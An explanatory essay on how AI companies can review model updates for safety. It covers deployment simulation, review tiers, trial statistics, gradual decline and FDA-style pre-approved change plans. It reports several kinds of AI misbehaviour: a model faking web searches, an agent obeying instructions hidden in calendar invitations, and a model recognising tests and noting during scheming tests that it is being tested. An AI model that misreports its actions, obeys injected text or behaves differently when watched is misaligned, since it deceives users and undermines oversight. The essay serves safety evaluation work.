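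The simulation was good at predicting which way behaviour would change. In 13 cases where a kind of bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it got the direction right 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, though these included eight of the 11 where behaviour changed substantially.

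One forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times lower than the real figure of 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

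OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026). The method suits frequent updates because much of it is automated. Outside testers can do a weaker version with public conversations. Using a public collection from 2023–2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted in 63.9% of cases which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

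### Staged rollouts, risk scores and rollbacks

Releasing a model in stages helps if someone examines what it does for its first users. In 2026 OpenAI gave its own staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its safeguards before restoring access. If OpenAI had only asked those users whether they liked the model, it might have missed the problem, as happened in its trial of GPT-4o.

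Risk scores are harder for AI companies to copy. Meta had a long record of code changes to train its scoring models on, including hundreds that had caused serious incidents. An AI company that makes 62 updates a year, 5% of them harmful, would have about three harmful updates a year to train on. It will have to start with written rules and use test results to correct them.

Rollback works for models that run on the developer's own servers, though it can't undo irreversible harm. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run and know which protections it lacks. If an update blocked a type of attack, restoring the old version makes that attack possible again. A separate filter that works with both versions would let the developer restore the old model and keep the protection.

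### A year's plan for 250 review days

Suppose a company has one safety review team, which works 250 days a year. The company expects to release two major models, ten minor updates and 50 small changes in that year. If the team divides its time equally, each release gets about four days of review. That is far too short for a new model and longer than most system prompt edits need.

The company could use tiers instead:

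| Tier | Typical updates | Number a year | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | New pre-trained model, or a large rise in dangerous abilities | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Minor | Further training, new tools or weaker safeguards | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Small | Routine prompt edits, stricter filters or repairs to the surrounding program | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 62 | | 230 |

This leaves only 20 days of slack, or 8% of the year. If updates arrived at random and the team reviewed them in order of arrival, the average update would wait about 106 working days for its review to begin. Many one-day checks would be stuck behind 40-day reviews. If small changes could interrupt longer reviews, they would wait only about an hour on average. Companies plan major models months ahead, so real waits should be shorter, but the order of reviews clearly affects how long updates wait.

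An update's tier should depend on more than what changed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering two further questions for medical devices that use generative AI: how independently the device acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. An AI company could apply it by putting each update in the highest tier that any of the three questions suggests. For example, letting an existing model make bank payments without approval could count as major, even though its weights are the same. A prompt edit that affects how the model talks to suicidal users could count as minor.

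The research on narrow training suggests that any change to the weights should be classified as at least minor. If ten of the 50 small changes involve training, classifying them as minor raises the plan's total from 230 days to 320. The company would have to hire more reviewers, automate more of the work or combine those changes into fewer updates.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a live model is hurting people, the company should release the repair after a quick check and finish the review afterwards.

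### What if an update is in the wrong tier?

Suppose each day of review has a 10% chance of finding a particular problem. A one-day review then finds it 10% of the time, a ten-day review 65% and a 40-day review almost 99%. The company will probably release a harmful minor update if it wrongly treats that update as small.

Putting a change in too high a tier takes extra time. Treating two small changes as minor updates uses up 18 of the 20 spare days, and treating one minor update as major adds 30 days. A manager whose launch depends on the choice will be tempted to pick the lower tier, so someone else should choose.

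The one-day check can't find every fault, so it should mainly identify updates that need a longer review. The team could compare the old and new versions on hundreds of topics and replay a sample of real conversations. If behaviour changes unexpectedly, the update moves up a tier and waits for the longer review.

If a fault gets through the short review, the company should stop the rollout, give the update the longer review and recheck other updates that got a short review for the same reason. Otherwise, a bad rule for deciding which updates get the short review could keep letting through the same kind of mistake.

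A few random checks can easily miss changes that are in the wrong tier. If five of the 50 small changes are in the wrong tier and the team gives two random ones a full review, it has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the five.

### What can 3,000 clean trials show?

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 trials and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. If all 3,000 pass, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. For any large n, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n.

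A failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for bad jokes but not for help with a weapon. A service with a million conversations a day could have up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The sample would have about a 10% chance of including one. Searching for attacks is a better way to find such failures, though, as *CART* acknowledges, it doesn't show how often they happen in real use.

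Testers may also learn less from the 3,000 trials than the formula suggests. If the trials are 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 1 in 10. If all 3,000 trials are independent but the grader misses half of all failures, the limit is about 1 in 500. The trials must also resemble real use, which changes when users get new tools or find new tasks.

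### How small declines add up

If a company accepts any update that is at most 2% worse than the last one, the model could be 27% worse after 12 updates (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27). A model that initially gave harmful answers 5% of the time could then give them 6.3% of the time, even though every update had passed.

The company can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that had a full review. If it allows a total decline of 5%, it will reject the third update, because 1.02^3 is 1.061.

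A fixed baseline also makes the decline much easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 5.1% between neighbouring versions, testers would have to grade about 750,000 answers from each version. For the full rise from 5% to 6.3%, they would need about 4,700 from each. If the company has kept all 12 versions, it can then search them to find when the decline happened.

Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the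 reverse, so every two approved updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version let both scores fall well below their starting values.

Comparing updates only with the first version also worked badly. In a simulation where the software first improved and then went through good and bad periods, this rule let it lose much of its gains because it was still acceptable compared with the original. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented most of the decline.

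The stricter rules approved large improvements more slowly. Feng and colleagues add that their two stricter rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that one solution may be a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

The simulations involved two scores, while an AI developer may track hundreds. But the advice to compare each update with both the last version and a fixed baseline should still apply. The baseline should be a version of the model, not an old set of tests, so that testers who discover a new attack can run it on both the update and the baseline, provided the company has kept the old model.

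### Changes approved in advance

The FDA already has a system for medical AI that changes after approval. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can describe its intended updates in a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

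A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which should be few and specific. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the pass marks. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. The test data must stay separate from the training data. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to its plan for updates. This makes it harder to repeat a test until the update passes by luck. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will monitor the device and when they would go back to an earlier version.

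In one of the FDA's examples, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows further training to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects enough real emergencies. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

In another version of the example, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't cover this ability or how to test it, so the manufacturer has to apply again before offering it. AI developers could use the same rule. An update planned as minor should get a major review if tests reveal an important new ability.

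*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same pass marks as the original on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The developer also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

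These plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Those authorisations show that the system can operate, but they don't show whether it prevents harm.

An AI company could write a similar plan for making its model refuse fewer harmless medical questions. The plan would allow further training on such questions but no new tools. It might let harmful medical answers rise by at most 2% from the last version and 5% from the baseline, and require scores on dangerous biology to stay the same within the margin of error. An outside body would approve the plan before the company saw any results. The company could then release each update that passed.

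The comparison has limits. A medical device has a stated use, so the FDA can decide which errors matter and which patients to include in a test, whereas people use a general chatbot for almost anything. The FDA's system also has legal force. Selling a device that doesn't follow its plan can break the law, while an AI company's own plan might be only a promise.

Even in medicine, regulators haven't settled how to handle general models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices. The EU AI Act also lets developers of high-risk systems define some changes in advance, but without specifying how much detail they must give (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). Pre-approved plans will probably work best for narrow updates with a clear purpose, at least at first.

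### Deep tests, unfixed findings and the power to stop

Some tests, such as outside red teaming and long tasks for agents, take too long to repeat before every release. A company could run them every six months on whichever model people are using. It could also give outside testers a version that stays fixed for two months, so they don't have to start again after each update.

Testing on a regular schedule also catches changes in behaviour that happen while a model is in use, which a company would miss if it tested only before releasing each new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from edits to the system prompt, and some from changes in what people asked.

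In the example plan, two ten-day deep tests would use all 20 spare days and leave no time for mistakes. Cutting each minor review from ten days to eight would free another 20 days. The deep tests also need protection from the release schedule, or the company will postpone them whenever a launch runs late.

Testers will find problems that the company can't fix at once, just as security scanners do. A company needs a list of these findings, with enough detail to show what it has put off and for how long. An invented entry might look like this:

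| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations in 4% of trials |
| First found | 3 March, during a deep test |
| Versions affected | Current version and the two before it |
| Temporary protection | Agent must ask before sending any message |
| Person responsible and deadline | Head of agent safety, 1 June |
| When to stop releases | Rate above 8%, or any confirmed victim |

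If the deadline passes, someone senior should have to fix the problem or sign a new exception with a reason. Testers should repeat the test after every update, using new wording as well as the old, because a model may learn to resist only the examples it was trained on.

The length of the list is a poor measure of safety because, like security debt, the list can grow when testers search harder. If the company rewards managers for a short list, they may look for fewer problems. The company should therefore record how much testing it did, how many serious findings are open, and how old those findings are.

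Evaluations help only if someone can act on a bad result. A company could let one person on duty pause a rollout or restore the old version without asking permission, and require evidence that the problem is fixed before anyone resumes the rollout. It could also decide in advance which results stop releases, as Google does with error budgets.

### Would models and companies behave differently from the plan?

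Models may behave better in tests than in real use if they recognise the tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its work as coming from tests or real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Recognising a test when asked does not mean the model will cheat on it. Still, in some tests of whether it would scheme against its developers, the model wrote in its reasoning about 27% of the time that it was being tested. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that it is being tested, so it is a good check on ordinary behaviour.

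This is harder for agents, because the new model may take actions whose results nobody recorded. OpenAI tried using another model to simulate those results. When a model was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original code, past results and read-only access to other services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. That is encouraging, but developers still need artificial tests for dangerous requests that real users have never made, and a model may recognise those as tests.

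Competition is a harder problem because a company that spends 40 days reviewing a major model may lose customers to one that spends five. Tiers reduce the delay, since 50 of the 62 updates in the example need only one day of review. Testers can also begin on a major model before its training ends, and pre-approved plans could make some updates faster than under case-by-case review. But a company under pressure can still shorten the 40 days or classify a major model as minor. Outside approval of the tiers would make that more difficult, and a rule that also covered its competitors would reduce the temptation.

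Some abilities will be discovered only after release, when users try new prompts or connect the model to new tools. Longer testing beforehand makes this less likely but can't rule it out. A company can prepare by widening access slowly, treating new tools as updates and repeating its deep tests on models already in use. If a dangerous ability then appears, the company can restrict the model while it investigates. It can no longer restrict a model once it has published the weights, so it has to run the deep tests before publishing them.
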